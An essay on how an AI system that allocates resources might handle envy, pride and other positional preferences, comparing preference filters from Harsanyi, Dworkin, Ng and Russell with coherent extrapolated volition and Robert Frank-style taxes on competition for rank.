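The first filter comes from Harsanyi's earlier essay, the second from Dworkin, the third from Ng, and the fourth from Russell's slides. Goodin's essay defends filtering in general, and his objection to sadism would presumably cover the second wish. Counting only welfare preferences usually gives the same answers as dropping external ones, but a theory that treats rank as part of welfare could count the first wish in full.

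Three of the filters give no weight to a wish to see a rival nation humbled. Ng's would count both the pleasure of the victors and the misery of the defeated. If each person in a large nation took a little pleasure in humiliating a small one, their total pleasure could outweigh the small nation's misery, just as it could with no filter.

These proposals disagree more about the wish for less inequality. Harsanyi's earlier list would not exclude it, because a person can want equality without envying anyone. Dworkin would exclude it because it concerns how much other people have, and would treat it as an opinion about justice to be settled by argument. Someone who dislikes inequality wants the poor to have more and may want the rich to have less, and Russell's rule would remove only the second wish. The average participant in the experiments that Fehr and Charness reviewed had both attitudes,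 so an AI following this rule would count their generosity toward people who have less than they do and ignore their objection to people who have more.

A parent's wish for her child to become a good doctor is harmless, but a wish for the child to come top of the class is a rivalrous preference held on the child's behalf. In Russell's model, a parent with the second wish has a positive caring factor towards her own child and a negative one towards the classmates. Harsanyi's earlier list doesn't obviously cover this wish, since the parent neither envies the other children nor bears them malice.

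### Losing kindness along with malice

Filtering out external preferences can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a mother could spend her savings on a holiday worth 5 to her, or on music lessons worth 3 to her son. She gives his benefit twice the weight of her own, so the lessons are worth 6 to her and they both want the lessons. An AI that ignores external preferences compares 5 with 3 and books the holiday.

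Defenders of the filter can reply that the savings are hers. The AI should ignore her love for her son when it decides how much each family gets, but then let her spend her share as she likes. This is a good answer as long as people keep making such decisions themselves, but it helps less if the AI runs the household.

The AI could instead first rule out anything that everyone likes less than some other option, and apply the filter only to what remains. The family would then get its music lessons. But this can have odd results, as Sen's story of the prude, the lewd man and the book shows. If the choice is between the lewd man reading the book and nobody reading it, the AI lets him read it, because he would enjoy it and the filter removes the prude's disapproval. If the AI could also make the prude read it, both men would prefer that to the lewd man reading it, so the AI would rule out the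 lewd man reading it. It would then apply the filter to the two remaining options and choose that nobody reads the book, because the prude would hate reading it. Adding an option that the AI doesn't choose would therefore stop the lewd man from getting the book.

Sen and Williams are willing to give up unanimity in cases like this. They argue that if rights matter in themselves, a desire about one's own reading may deserve more weight than an equally strong desire about somebody else's. This is reasonable for the prude, but the mother's case is harder because her generosity doesn't threaten anyone's rights.

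If the AI kept kind preferences and dropped only malicious ones, it would not book the holiday, but it would favour people whom others love. If two parents each have a caring factor of 0.5 towards their daughter, her well-being has a weight of 2 in Russell's sum, while that of an orphan whom nobody loves has a weight of 1. The AI would therefore give medicine to the daughter even if the orphan needed it somewhat more. Dworkin's filter avoids this, and so does Ng's unless it counts the parents' grief.

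Dropping all external preferences creates a different problem for those who cannot state their own preferences, such as animals and people not yet born. They are often protected only because others care about them. To protect them, an AI that ignored such concern would have to count their interests directly, so its designers would need to decide whose interests count as well as which preferences do.

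### Telling envy from a complaint

Envy and a sense of unfairness can lead to the same behaviour. Ben may support a tax on Ana's inheritance because he thinks inherited wealth is unjust, or because he dislikes seeing her with more than he has. Resentment, unlike envy, always includes a moral complaint, so Harsanyi goes too far in excluding both. His list would exclude, for example, a woman's resentment at being paid less for the same work because of her sex.

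Ben's response to inequalities that favour him can help distinguish envy from principle. If he objects only when he is behind, envy is the more likely explanation, but if he would also support a tax on his own inheritance, he probably objects on principle. An AI with access to many of his choices could apply this test. The test would be less useful for someone who had never been ahead of anybody, which is most common among the poorest people.

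Mistakes here would tend to favour those already on top, and so would a filter that removed envy but not pride. Ben's envy would no longer offset Ana's pride, so the AI could give everything to her, as it could if she alone cared about rank. Harsanyi's list names envy but not pride and could produce this result if taken literally, so Russell was right to treat the two as a pair.

### Who decides what to remove

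Whoever chooses the filter seems to be imposing values on everyone else. This objection is especially awkward for Harsanyi and Russell. Harsanyi believed that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own preferences, and he later called it morally unacceptable to make competent adults live by other people's value judgments. Russell says that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be, but a few pages later he suggests that they ignore some preferences.

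Both can reply that the filter concerns only what other people, and machines acting for them, owe the sadist, and not what is good for him. Seeing Ben suffer may be exactly what he wants and may satisfy him completely, but under the filter nobody has a duty to provide it. Developers have to take a moral position either way, because counting sadism would mean deciding that Ben should bear the harm of another man's cruelty.

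This defence works best for sadism, whose whole point is to hurt someone, and less well for ordinary ambition. Harsanyi included social status and success among the things people basically want, along with money and love. He also mentioned that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had tried to separate legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but found that Nelson had given no clear test. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but he didn't supply one. A developer who used his list would therefore have to decide case by case whether a wish for promotion over a colleague was a wish for success or a form of envy.

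A rule that drops every external preference gives the developer less discretion, but the developer must still decide how to treat mixed cases such as Ana's wish to be richer than Ben. The rule also gives people a reason to disguise what they want. A Danish nationalist who knows that the AI ignores any wish to see Sweden humbled can say instead that he is worried about Denmark's security. If the AI believes him, the rule mainly penalises people who are honest about their rivalries.

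### The pain that remains

Ignoring Ben's wish to keep up with Ana doesn't make him any happier when he falls behind. The AI that gave Ana 31 units and Ben 10, instead of 20 each, would make the same choice if it ignored comparisons, because the total would be 41 instead of 40. Ben would be just as miserable, but the AI would no longer count his misery.

Ng's approach still counts Ben's pain, since misery reduces happiness whatever causes it. But if that pain counts against Ana's success, the AI may have to hold her back to spare his feelings, which the other filters were meant to prevent. The AI would also have to do more for people who took their rivals' success badly than for those who took it well.

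A compromise would be to count Ben's pain as a reason to help him but not as a reason to hold Ana back. The AI could help him find work he enjoyed, but it could not block her promotion. If only her failure would comfort him, though, he will go on suffering.

Some envy may also deserve more sympathy than Harsanyi gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Rawls's view that inequality can become so great that it inevitably damages the self-respect of those at the bottom. On this view, their envy is then excusable, and satisfying it would make them better off. Rawls hoped that equal rights and limits on inequality would keep such envy rare. But smaller gaps might not help Ben much, because his rival is his neighbour, and people tend to envy those they see as competitors rather than those far above them.

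## Whether rivalrous wishes would survive reflection

A developer who filters out Ana's wish to outrank Ben decides for her which of her wishes count. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would leave that decision to Ana as she would be if she knew more and had thought for longer. If that wiser Ana no longer cared about outranking Ben, the developer would have no such wish to filter out.

### From what people ask for to what they would agree on

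In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense, then, he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. To find it, the AI would extrapolate, or predict how Fred's wishes would change under better conditions.

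In Arbital's later account, the AI works out what people would want after three such changes. The first is learning the relevant facts, which Fred does not know. The second is considering more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against another family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a society. The third is understanding themselves better. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may believe he is acting out of kindness. If he could see all his emotions, he might find that he was mostly bitter towards people who wear green shoes, and change his mind.

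The 2004 version also asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan, so it leaves the killing out of his volition.

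After doing this for everyone, the AI acts only where the results agree. Agreement here is not a simple majority, because strength of feeling counts. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. Objections also carry more weight than requests, and the AI needs more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. (By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that the AI should start out with these rules. He saw CEV as a first step that would let humanity choose what came next.)

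A CEV-based AI would leave alone matters on which people's volitions disagree. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably object, on reflection, to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so a CEV-based AI would prevent that. People might not agree on the best pizza topping, so it would let them choose their own.

### What this means for first place

If Ana and Ben each still want to be the richer of the two after extrapolation, their volitions disagree about who should be ahead, so the AI pursues neither wish. The same rule should keep the AI from backing Sweden against Denmark, because the strong opposition of six million Danes ought to be enough to stop it. An AI that added up utilities would back Sweden.

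It is harder for the AI to stay neutral about who comes first than about pizza, though. Ana and Ben can eat different pizzas, but almost anything the AI does about housing or energy will make one of them richer than the other. If it builds a power station next to Ana's land, she may become richer than Ben even though nobody's volition required that outcome. If it does nothing, whoever is richer now will probably stay richer.

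Arbital suggests how to choose between people's wishes, using the example of someone who can bring two people only one kind of juice. That person should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, they should look for a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. A coin toss could also decide who gets first place. If neither Ana nor Ben wanted a contest that the other could win by fraud, the AI could prevent fraud.

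CEV gives less protection to a minority that nearly everyone else wants to keep down. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people would still be selfish after extrapolation. They wouldn't vote for a hell they would have to live in, but they might vote to exclude the other 20% from any say in the future. He thought it would be dangerous for the programmers to try to rule this out in advance, because they could easily rule out something good by mistake.

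Arbital later added a safeguard. The AI would extrapolate the joint volition of the project's contributors and use it to approve or reject the result for humanity. After a rejection, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down. The restart would exclude a would-be tyrant's wish to rule, but not Ana's wish to be richer than Ben if she would look after him even when she had power over him.

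### An argument about status in 2010

In a 2010 online argument about whether an AI could serve people who wanted status, one participant drew on celebrity memoirs he had been reading. Some of the people in them enjoyed their possessions in private, while others wanted above all to be more important than everyone around them. He thought that serving the first group would be hard for an AI and serving the second would be impossible. He concluded that reconciling all human values would not be much easier than reconciling all possible values. He also objected to teaching the status-seekers to want something else, because such an AI was meant to preserve people's basic goals.

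His conclusion goes too far, because the wants Ana and Ben share don't help them agree about who comes first. Both want food, health, company and a long life, so they do have far more in common with each other than with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Another participant replied that if the AI extrapolated a film star's wishes, she would realise that not everyone can have high status, so people would have to settle on some solution. But everyone who enters a chess tournament knows that only one player can win, and they all still want to win. The film star has a reason to settle only if settling would make her better off, and it would rarely do so for pure rivals.

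Another participant replied that status does not dominate what people want. A middle-class person today lives far better than a king did in 4000 BC, and the participant doubted that anyone with normal human motives would really prefer to be the king. Others brought up Kim Jong Il, who kept North Korea closed although opening it would have made the country richer. But he already had good cognac and a collection of 20,000 films, so he wasn't giving up much comfort for power. The man who had started the argument guessed that 75% of people would say they would rather have been the king. He gave only even odds that the true figure lay between 25% and 95%, so his guess is very weak evidence.

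Even if nearly everyone preferred modern medicine to a crown, they might still want status once an AI had given everyone medicine.

### Keeping everyone in their present place

One participant proposed fully satisfying everyone's non-positional wishes and preserving the existing ranking for positional ones. The participant reasoned that building such an AI might require the cooperation of high-status people, who would lose a great deal under an egalitarian version of CEV.

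A deal that makes everyone richer and moves nobody down is attractive if people care only about their rank. If they care about the size of the gap, they also have to agree on what to preserve. Suppose Ana has 6 units and Ben has 3, and each values their own units plus their lead over the other.

| | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
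| Both get ten times as much | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Both get 54 more | 60 | 57 | 63 | 54 |

Ana stays ahead of Ben in every row. She would rather keep the ratio of their wealth the same, while he would rather keep the difference the same. Keeping the ratio makes Ben ten times as rich but no better off by his own standards.

The proposal also satisfies only the wish to keep one's rank, because nobody could ever rise. If the AI cured ageing as well, Ben might spend thousands of years in second place. Many people owe their present rank to conquest, inheritance or discrimination, and the AI would make those advantages permanent. Preserving the order would also destroy what people value about rank in some contests, such as chess, where a title means little if the champion cannot lose it.

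If people knew that the AI would freeze the ranking on a certain date, they would also scramble to climb it before then. Such a freeze would give them a reason to fight over the AI's starting conditions, which Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid.

The best defence of the plan is that Ben might do worse without it. If powerful people would otherwise block the AI, he can accept second place in return for good health and a fine house. But that makes the plan a bargain with the powerful, and it would be surprising if most people, who are not near the top, also chose it on reflection.

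### Why such wishes might fade

Some rivalrous wishes depend on beliefs that may be false. A man may want his faith to triumph because he thinks God commands it, or want a neighbouring country to be weak because he thinks it is planning an attack. If he is wrong, a better-informed version of him would have no reason to want either. In the 2010 discussion, someone argued similarly that many people who need to dominate others fear they will be unsafe or unloved otherwise. Correcting that fear would not change what they value. A critic replied that this was just a way of calling other people's values unhealthy. Each may be right about different people. A bully who fears contempt could stop wanting to dominate others once he felt secure, but one who simply enjoys giving orders would not.

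More knowledge can also make rivalry worse. When it became easy for Norwegians to look up each other's incomes, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people widened.

Rivalry might also fade because it has lost its original purpose. Perhaps people want high rank because it brought their ancestors food and mates, and an AI could feed everyone regardless of rank. But people often keep valuing something after it has lost its original purpose. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) starts with hunger, a heuristic that guides people to the right diet although few understand nutrition. It argues that in more complicated cases, people come to endorse the values such heuristics lead them to, beyond the heuristics' original purpose.

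*Ethics is not geometry* makes a related argument about sex. Evolution made sex enjoyable because it leads to children, yet we don't say that people who use contraception are making a mistake. By the same reasoning, a taste for sugar or for fighting is a preference rather than an error, and the essay finds no consistent rule for telling evolved preferences from evolved biases. So Ana could learn exactly why evolution gave her the wish to outrank Ben and still want to outrank him just as much.

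Under CEV, Ana would judge her own desires. If she wished she were less competitive, the AI could treat her rivalry as it treated Fred's hatred. This would probably remove more envy than pride, because far more people admire their own ambition or patriotism than their own envy. Ben might then renounce his wish to pull Ana down while she kept her wish to stay above him. Yudkowsky's procedure also takes into account whether a person wants a given desire included in their volition at all, and a patriot could want their patriotism included.

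Predicted regret is a less reliable guide than Fred's case suggests. In the comments on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one reader imagines humans designing a utopia for dogs and removing the dominance hierarchy from their minds. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another reader warns that not complaining about a change is different from choosing it willingly. Ana might never miss her interest in rank if an AI removed it, but the same might be true if it removed all her other interests instead.

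The essay describes a hunter who wants to become chief of his tribe. With a different upbringing, he might have been a vegetarian mathematician, so the essay concludes that there is nothing he "really" wants. A commenter answers that the AI would ask the wiser self what the present person should get, not what the wiser self would want. In the same way, you can recommend a film you have no wish to see again. This is a good reply, but it means rivalrous wishes could still affect what the AI does even if they faded completely on reflection. A wiser Ana who no longer cared about rank might still advise the AI to let the present Ana win, and a wiser Ben might say the same about the present Ben.

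### Why they might last

Reflection can expose some preferences as confused. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Ana's preferences, by contrast, are consistent. She prefers a lead of 3 over Ben to a lead of 2, a lead of 2 to a lead of 1, and a lead of 3 to a lead of 1. She can know how rich everyone is, that Ben has the same wish, and that they can't both succeed, without any of this contradicting what she wants. Ben could know the same facts without finding a contradiction in his own wishes, even though they conflict with Ana's.

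In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that requiring complete egoists to be coherent does little to bring them together, because Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Most people are less extreme, but they still want pleasure and status for themselves, their families and their communities. Carlsmith regards it as a convenient hypothesis, in need of evidence, that such wishes would disappear on reflection, or that people would get enough of what they want for themselves and turn to impartial aims.

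A wish to have more than a rival persists however rich someone becomes, because the rival can get richer too. This is a reason to doubt that very rich people would spend most of their money on others, an idea Forethought takes seriously. Another is how little billionaires give now. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

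Loyalty to one's own group may be equally durable. An essay in Slate Star Codex Abridged, a shortened edition of the blog, considers people who would help their own citizens first, and not because they think foreign countries would waste the money. Others say we should treat foreigners exactly like fellow citizens. Facts seem unable to resolve this disagreement, but the writer doubts that many people follow the second view to its conclusion. He has never heard anyone seriously propose moving most of the US Medicaid budget, which pays for poor Americans' health care, to clinics in Africa, where the money would go further.

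If he is right, partiality survives even in people whose principles reject it. But a Dane can favour Danes without wanting Sweden to fall behind. Reflection might therefore remove a wish for victory without removing partiality, especially if that wish depended on hatred or false beliefs.

People may also refuse to follow what they would conclude after long reflection. Forethought compares them to politicians who choose like-minded advisers and ask how to carry out their programme, not whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealised selves alien, and that hearing the arguments might not help, just as it would be hard to convince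 a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy was important.

Forethought is predicting what people will do, whereas an AI that followed CEV would act on Ana's extrapolated wishes whether or not she acted on them herself. But CEV is also supposed to extrapolate people in the way they want. If Ana doesn't want a wiser self to overrule her, an AI that respects this has to keep counting her present wish to outrank Ben. If it overrules her anyway, she can make the same complaint she could make about a developer's filter. Yudkowsky accepts that a human friend should stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI.

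### From "your claim is like mine" to "I give up mine"

Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who says it would be fair for him to own the world. To decide whether programmers should listen to people like Dennis, Yudkowsky asks everyone else what to do, but says he will delete each adviser's own name before reading the advice. If Ana writes "Give the world to Ana", he will see only "Give the world to". Since Ana can't name herself owner instead of Dennis, the best general policy she can recommend is to ignore such claims.

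This is a good argument about what programmers should do. It is weaker as a reason for Ana to stop wanting to be first. She might reason like this:

1. Ben wants to be first as much as I do.
2. An outsider has no more reason to help me than to help him.
3. So an AI that acts for both of us should not take my side.
4. So I should stop wanting to be first.

Ana can accept the first three statements and reject the fourth. If two children need the last dose of a medicine, their parents may agree that the doctor should toss a coin, but each parent will still hope that their own child gets it. To accept the fourth statement, Ana would also have to believe that she should want only what an outsider would have reason to support. Some people hold themselves to that standard, and reflection might persuade more people to do so. But it is a moral commitment, and Ana could know everything about Ben's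 wishes without making it.

Deleting names also doesn't remove advice that favours the adviser indirectly. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines Carol, who is rich and wants the AI to weight people by their current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants it to count future generations. Neither has to name herself in her advice. Members of the largest faith could likewise recommend that the AI side with the majority.

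People may accept CEV because each side expects to win. Yudkowsky imagines Islamist programmers who agree to extrapolate all of humanity because they expect that everyone who knew more would convert to Islam. An atheist could agree because she expects that everyone who knew more would reject it. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method. The comparison works for people who want to know which religion is true, since whoever turned out to be wrong would have learned something. But someone who wanted his own side to win, whether or not it was right, would see the result only as a defeat.

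## Taxes, caps and other charges on competition for position

If Ana and Ben still want to outrank each other after long reflection, they may at least agree that they spend too much on competing. Economists have proposed ways to reduce that spending without requiring anyone to change what they want.

When Ana moves ahead, Ben falls behind, and she doesn't compensate him. Economists call an uncompensated effect on other people an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Robert Frank describes a positional externality among job candidates in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004). A good interview suit looks better than the other candidates' suits, so each expensive purchase makes everyone else's suit look worse. If all the candidates spend more, each has the same chance of getting the job as before. They might all prefer a limit on spending, but strangers applying for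 the same job can't easily negotiate one.

### Working to get ahead

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal incomes, and each can earn an extra $100 a week by giving up leisure worth $80 to them. Both have a degree of positionality of 0.40, the average among the Costa Rican students. If only Ana does the extra work, she gains $60 from having the money and $40 from moving ahead of Ben, so she is $20 better off after subtracting the lost leisure. Ben loses $40 by falling behind. If both do the extra work, neither moves ahead, and each gives up $80 of leisure for $60 of benefit. The table gives Ana's result first.

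| | Ben rests | Ben works |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rests | 0, 0 | −40, 20 |
| Ana works | 20, −40 | −20, −20 |

Ana is $20 better off working whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both work, and each ends up $20 worse off than if both had rested, though neither has moved ahead of the other.

People seem to work more to keep up with others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank cites a study of American women by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, which found that women were 16 to 25% more likely to look for paid work if their husbands earned less than their sisters' husbands.

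Frank compares this to an arms race. Rival nations spend too much on weapons because falling behind a rival in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in living standards. He points out that there would be no arms race if they cared equally about their relative position in both. Ana and Ben's case also depends on such a difference. If they cared about relative leisure as much as relative income, only $48 of the $80 would come from the leisure itself. By working more, they would lose that $48 and gain $60, so it would be a sensible choice for both.

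### How high the tax should be

A tax on earnings can correct the problem. Take a large town of identical people who each earn a wage w per hour. The government taxes earnings at a rate t and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. If c is a person's consumption, a is the average consumption in the town and v(h) is the value of the leisure lost by working h hours, each person's utility is

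U = c − da − v(h)

where d is the degree of positionality. One person's choice barely changes the average or the shared revenue. Each person therefore works until the take-home pay from a little more work just equals the value of the leisure it costs:

(1 − t)w = v′(h)

Here v′(h) is the value of leisure lost per extra hour. But if everyone works an extra hour, the average rises by w as well, so the hour is worth only (1 − d)w to each of them. The number of hours that would be best for everyone satisfies

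(1 − d)w = v′(h)

The two conditions are the same when t = d, so the best tax rate equals the degree of positionality.

With a d of 0.40, the tax rate is 40%. If everyone in the town faced Ana's choice, they would keep $60 of each extra $100 after tax. Their leisure is worth more than that, so they would rest. If it were worth only $50, they would go on working, and rightly, because a $100 rise for everyone is worth $60 to each of them. The tax therefore discourages only work that isn't worth doing when everyone does it.

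The rate is also what Ana's extra dollar costs other people. In a town of n people, her dollar raises average spending by 1/n dollars, which costs each person d/n dollars and the whole town d dollars. If people care about standing to different degrees, the total is the average of those degrees, and everyone should pay that rate. Carla should pay it even if she never compares herself with anyone, because her spending raises the average that other people compare themselves with.

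Thomas Aronsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman have worked out the theory for more complicated economies. Their results agree with this one in the simplest case. In a 2010 article on labour and capital taxes, they found that plausible degrees of positionality substantially raised the best tax rates on earnings. When incomes are unequal, the tax also has to redistribute money. In *Optimal Taxation and Social Preferences* (2023), they show that the best rate on an extra dollar of income is then the sum of a redistributive part and a corrective part. But a government can't just add 40 points to its existing rates, because concern about other people's consumption changes the redistributive part too.

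The corrective part of the tax also depends on how people compare themselves. If they dislike being either behind or ahead, a raise for the richest person bothers everyone else because it leaves them further behind, while a raise for the poorest pleases everyone above because it leaves them less far ahead. In the simplest version of this case, the corrective part subsidizes people at the bottom and taxes people at the top. But if people only want to be close to the average, those below it lose when it rises and those above it gain. These effects largely cancel, and the corrective tax can be zero. Both preferences sound like a dislike of inequality, so a survey that failed to distinguish them could lead a government to choose the wrong tax.

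Comparisons can also focus on one person. If a thousand people each lose a cent's worth of happiness for every dollar a celebrity spends, an exact corrective tax would charge him $10 per dollar spent, while a recluse with the same income would pay nothing. Each person's tax would then depend on how much others resented them, which is a good reason to prefer one rate for everybody, even if it is less exact.

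Leisure matters as well. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2009), in *Conspicuous Leisure*, found that concern for relative leisure offsets the case for higher taxes on earnings. In the simple town, if e is the degree of positionality for leisure, the best rate becomes

t = (d − e)/(1 − e)

The Costa Rican students' average degree of positionality for vacation was 0.36. If that figure holds for leisure in general, the best tax rate falls from 40% to about 6%. If leisure isn't positional at all, which the Swedish survey could not rule out, the rate stays at 40%. The case for a large tax therefore depends heavily on how positional leisure is, which nobody has measured well.

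### Taxing mansions, limiting hours and taxing diamonds

In his 2004 lecture, Frank argued for a more progressive income tax. In other work, including *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), he instead proposed a progressive tax on consumption. A household would pay tax on its income minus its savings, at rates that rose as it spent more. According to a hostile article from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, Frank's rates would rise from 10% on the first dollars taxed to 100% on the last.

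Suppose a rich family has $2 million to spend on enlarging its mansion. At a tax rate of 100%, it could spend $1 million on building and would owe the other $1 million in tax. If the other rich families it knows did the same, its mansion would rank the same among theirs as it would have without the tax. Frank therefore thinks the tax would harm such families very little.

Frank also thinks a tax at the top would slow what he calls an expenditure cascade. When the richest build bigger houses, people just below them come to expect bigger houses too, and so on down the income scale. An article in Cornell Alumni Magazine estimated that the tax could be worth several trillion dollars a year to the United States. That seems too optimistic, since it would mean that a large share of American spending buys only rank.

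Ana and Ben could also solve their problem by promising each other not to work the extra hours. Each would give up the chance to get ahead in return for not falling behind, and both would be $20 better off than if they both worked. A legal limit on working hours can do the same for millions of people who could never negotiate with each other. Such a limit is easy to understand, and we can see that Ana and Ben would vote for it without estimating a degree of positionality. But it also stops people who have good reason to work more. If Carla's leisure is worth only $50 to her, she could still earn the extra $100 under a 40% tax, but not under a limit. Frank makes a similar point about pollution, where a charge lets the firms with the highest cleanup costs keep polluting and pay for it.

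In *Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (1987), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng found that a government could tax goods people value for their price and leave buyers almost as well off. Suppose Ben wants to give someone a diamond worth $10,000. At $5,000 a carat, he buys two carats. If a tax doubles the price, he buys one carat for $10,000. His gift is still a $10,000 diamond, and the government has collected $5,000.

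Frank's mansion owners keep their rank only if their rivals cut back too, whereas Ben's diamond would impress people who knew its price even if nobody else bought one. But if the recipient likes large stones for their sparkle, the tax leaves her worse off. Few goods are wanted only for their price, so this kind of tax could not fund much government spending.

### What the evidence shows

The evidence that spending cascades down from the rich is suggestive. According to Frank's 2004 lecture, the median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income hardly changed. Frank, Bjornulf Ostvik-White and Adam Levine also compared 181 school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. After controlling for median income and school spending, they found that the median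 house cost about $38,000 more where this ratio was one unit higher. The median house price averaged just under $125,000 across the sample.

But rich families can push up the price of land by buying more of it, even if nobody cares how their house compares with the neighbours'. The correlation also can't show what a tax would do.

Many South Korean parents spend heavily on private lessons because other parents do, and the country had the lowest birth rate in the world. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) fitted a model to Korean data and used it to simulate policies. Without this status externality, the birth rate in the model was 28% higher. The best policy for the current generation was a 22% tax on education spending combined with moderate payments to parents. In the simulation, it reduced education spending by 39% and raised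 the birth rate by about 11%.

The tax might still harm later generations, because children who had fewer lessons would learn less. These results come from a model, not an actual tax, so they depend on how well the model describes Korean parents.

### Objections to taxing rank

Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but think Frank overstates the case for government action. They argue that other mechanisms reduce the waste. For example, a school can require uniforms without a tax on clothes. They also say that anyone who proposes coercion bears the burden of proof, and that Frank ignores familiar arguments against expanding government. Their challenge is fair where one organisation runs the whole contest, as a school does. A voluntary limit is much less likely in the contest for bigger houses, because no organisation runs it.

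People who can't compete in one way may compete in another. *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* quotes a critic who suggests that a father unable to leave his son a fortune might cultivate connections to get the son into an elite university. A tax on all consumption prevents people from avoiding it by switching their spending from houses to cars. But it doesn't cover time spent networking, so it would work best where money is the main way to get ahead.

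Politicians may be competing for position too. Reason's *Purchase Disorder* suggests that they build projects such as the Hoover Dam partly as monuments to themselves. If so, the tax could move money from taxpayers' competition for status to politicians' competition for it. Returning the revenue to taxpayers in equal shares, as in the simple town, would avoid this. If savings were exempt, people would still pay the tax when they spent the money. This weakens the article's other objection, that the exemption doesn't stop people from competing because saving only postpones consumption. The objection would succeed if people gained status from large fortunes they never spent.

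Ordinary and positional motives are also hard to separate. Frank replies that they often don't need separating. A family may buy an expensive house only because good schools are nearby, and the competition for such houses wastes money whether or not the parents care about outranking anybody. This reply is right, but it suggests that the government could also deal with the schools directly. However, Frank notes that pupils do better when their classmates come from better-off families, so equal school budgets would not stop parents from paying more to live in a richer area.

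David Friedman applies the same reasoning to schooling in *Following Arguments Where They Lead*. If schooling mainly helps people get ahead of each other, as he takes Frank to believe, then society spends far too much on it, yet Frank wants to spend more on public education. Both could be partly right, because schooling also makes people more productive, as Donald Hirsch noted. The right tax or subsidy depends on which effect is larger, and could differ between primary school and a fifth year of private tutoring.

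Some people object that the tax gives in to envy by making Ana pay because Ben minds. Frank answers that a tax on positional spending no more endorses envy than a charge on pollution endorses pollution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because smoke harms Ben whatever he thinks of it, while falling behind may harm him only because he minds. Frank takes this problem more seriously in his lecture, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that both parties contribute to an externality and that when they can't negotiate, the one who can adjust more cheaply should do so. Frank concedes that if the only harm were psychological, it might be best to let the envious bear it, because otherwise the state might seem to invite complaints. He bases his case mainly on practical harms such as worse schools.

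A better answer to this objection is that a government can refuse to count envy and still have reason to impose the tax. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compared a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption with one that gives it no weight, and found that the best tax rules were often very similar. In Ana's case, a government that ignored rank would count the $60 she gets from having the money and leave out the $40 she gets from moving ahead of Ben. It would still conclude that she should keep her $80 of leisure. The tax would then discourage her from giving up leisure for rank, regardless of how Ben feels. So a developer who filters out rivalrous preferences, as Harsanyi and Russell suggested, may still need to tax the behaviour those preferences cause.

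Competition for rank can also produce things everybody wants. *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* draws on Joseph Schumpeter's observation that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. Rich people who bought the first cars to show off helped pay to develop cheap ones. This is a reason to lower the tax, but not necessarily to abolish it. If a dollar spent on a luxury costs other people 40 cents in lost standing and brings later buyers 15 cents in better products, the right charge is 25 cents. But nobody knows in advance which luxuries will become useful to everyone. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) is more optimistic about markets, and argues that they tend to turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy.

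### An AI that charges for rank

Frank and Ng wrote about governments, but an AI that allocated resources could apply the same economics. It could charge people for moving ahead, sell places in a ranking and share out the money, or limit what anyone may spend on a contest.

Suppose first place is worth $10 to Ana and $4 to Ben, and second place is worth nothing to either. If they compete by working harder, Ana has to put in about $4 worth of effort before Ben gives up. An AI could toss a coin instead. It could also auction first place, which Ana would win for $4, and split the money equally between them.

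| Method | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest of effort | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Auction with shared proceeds | 8 | 2 | 10 |

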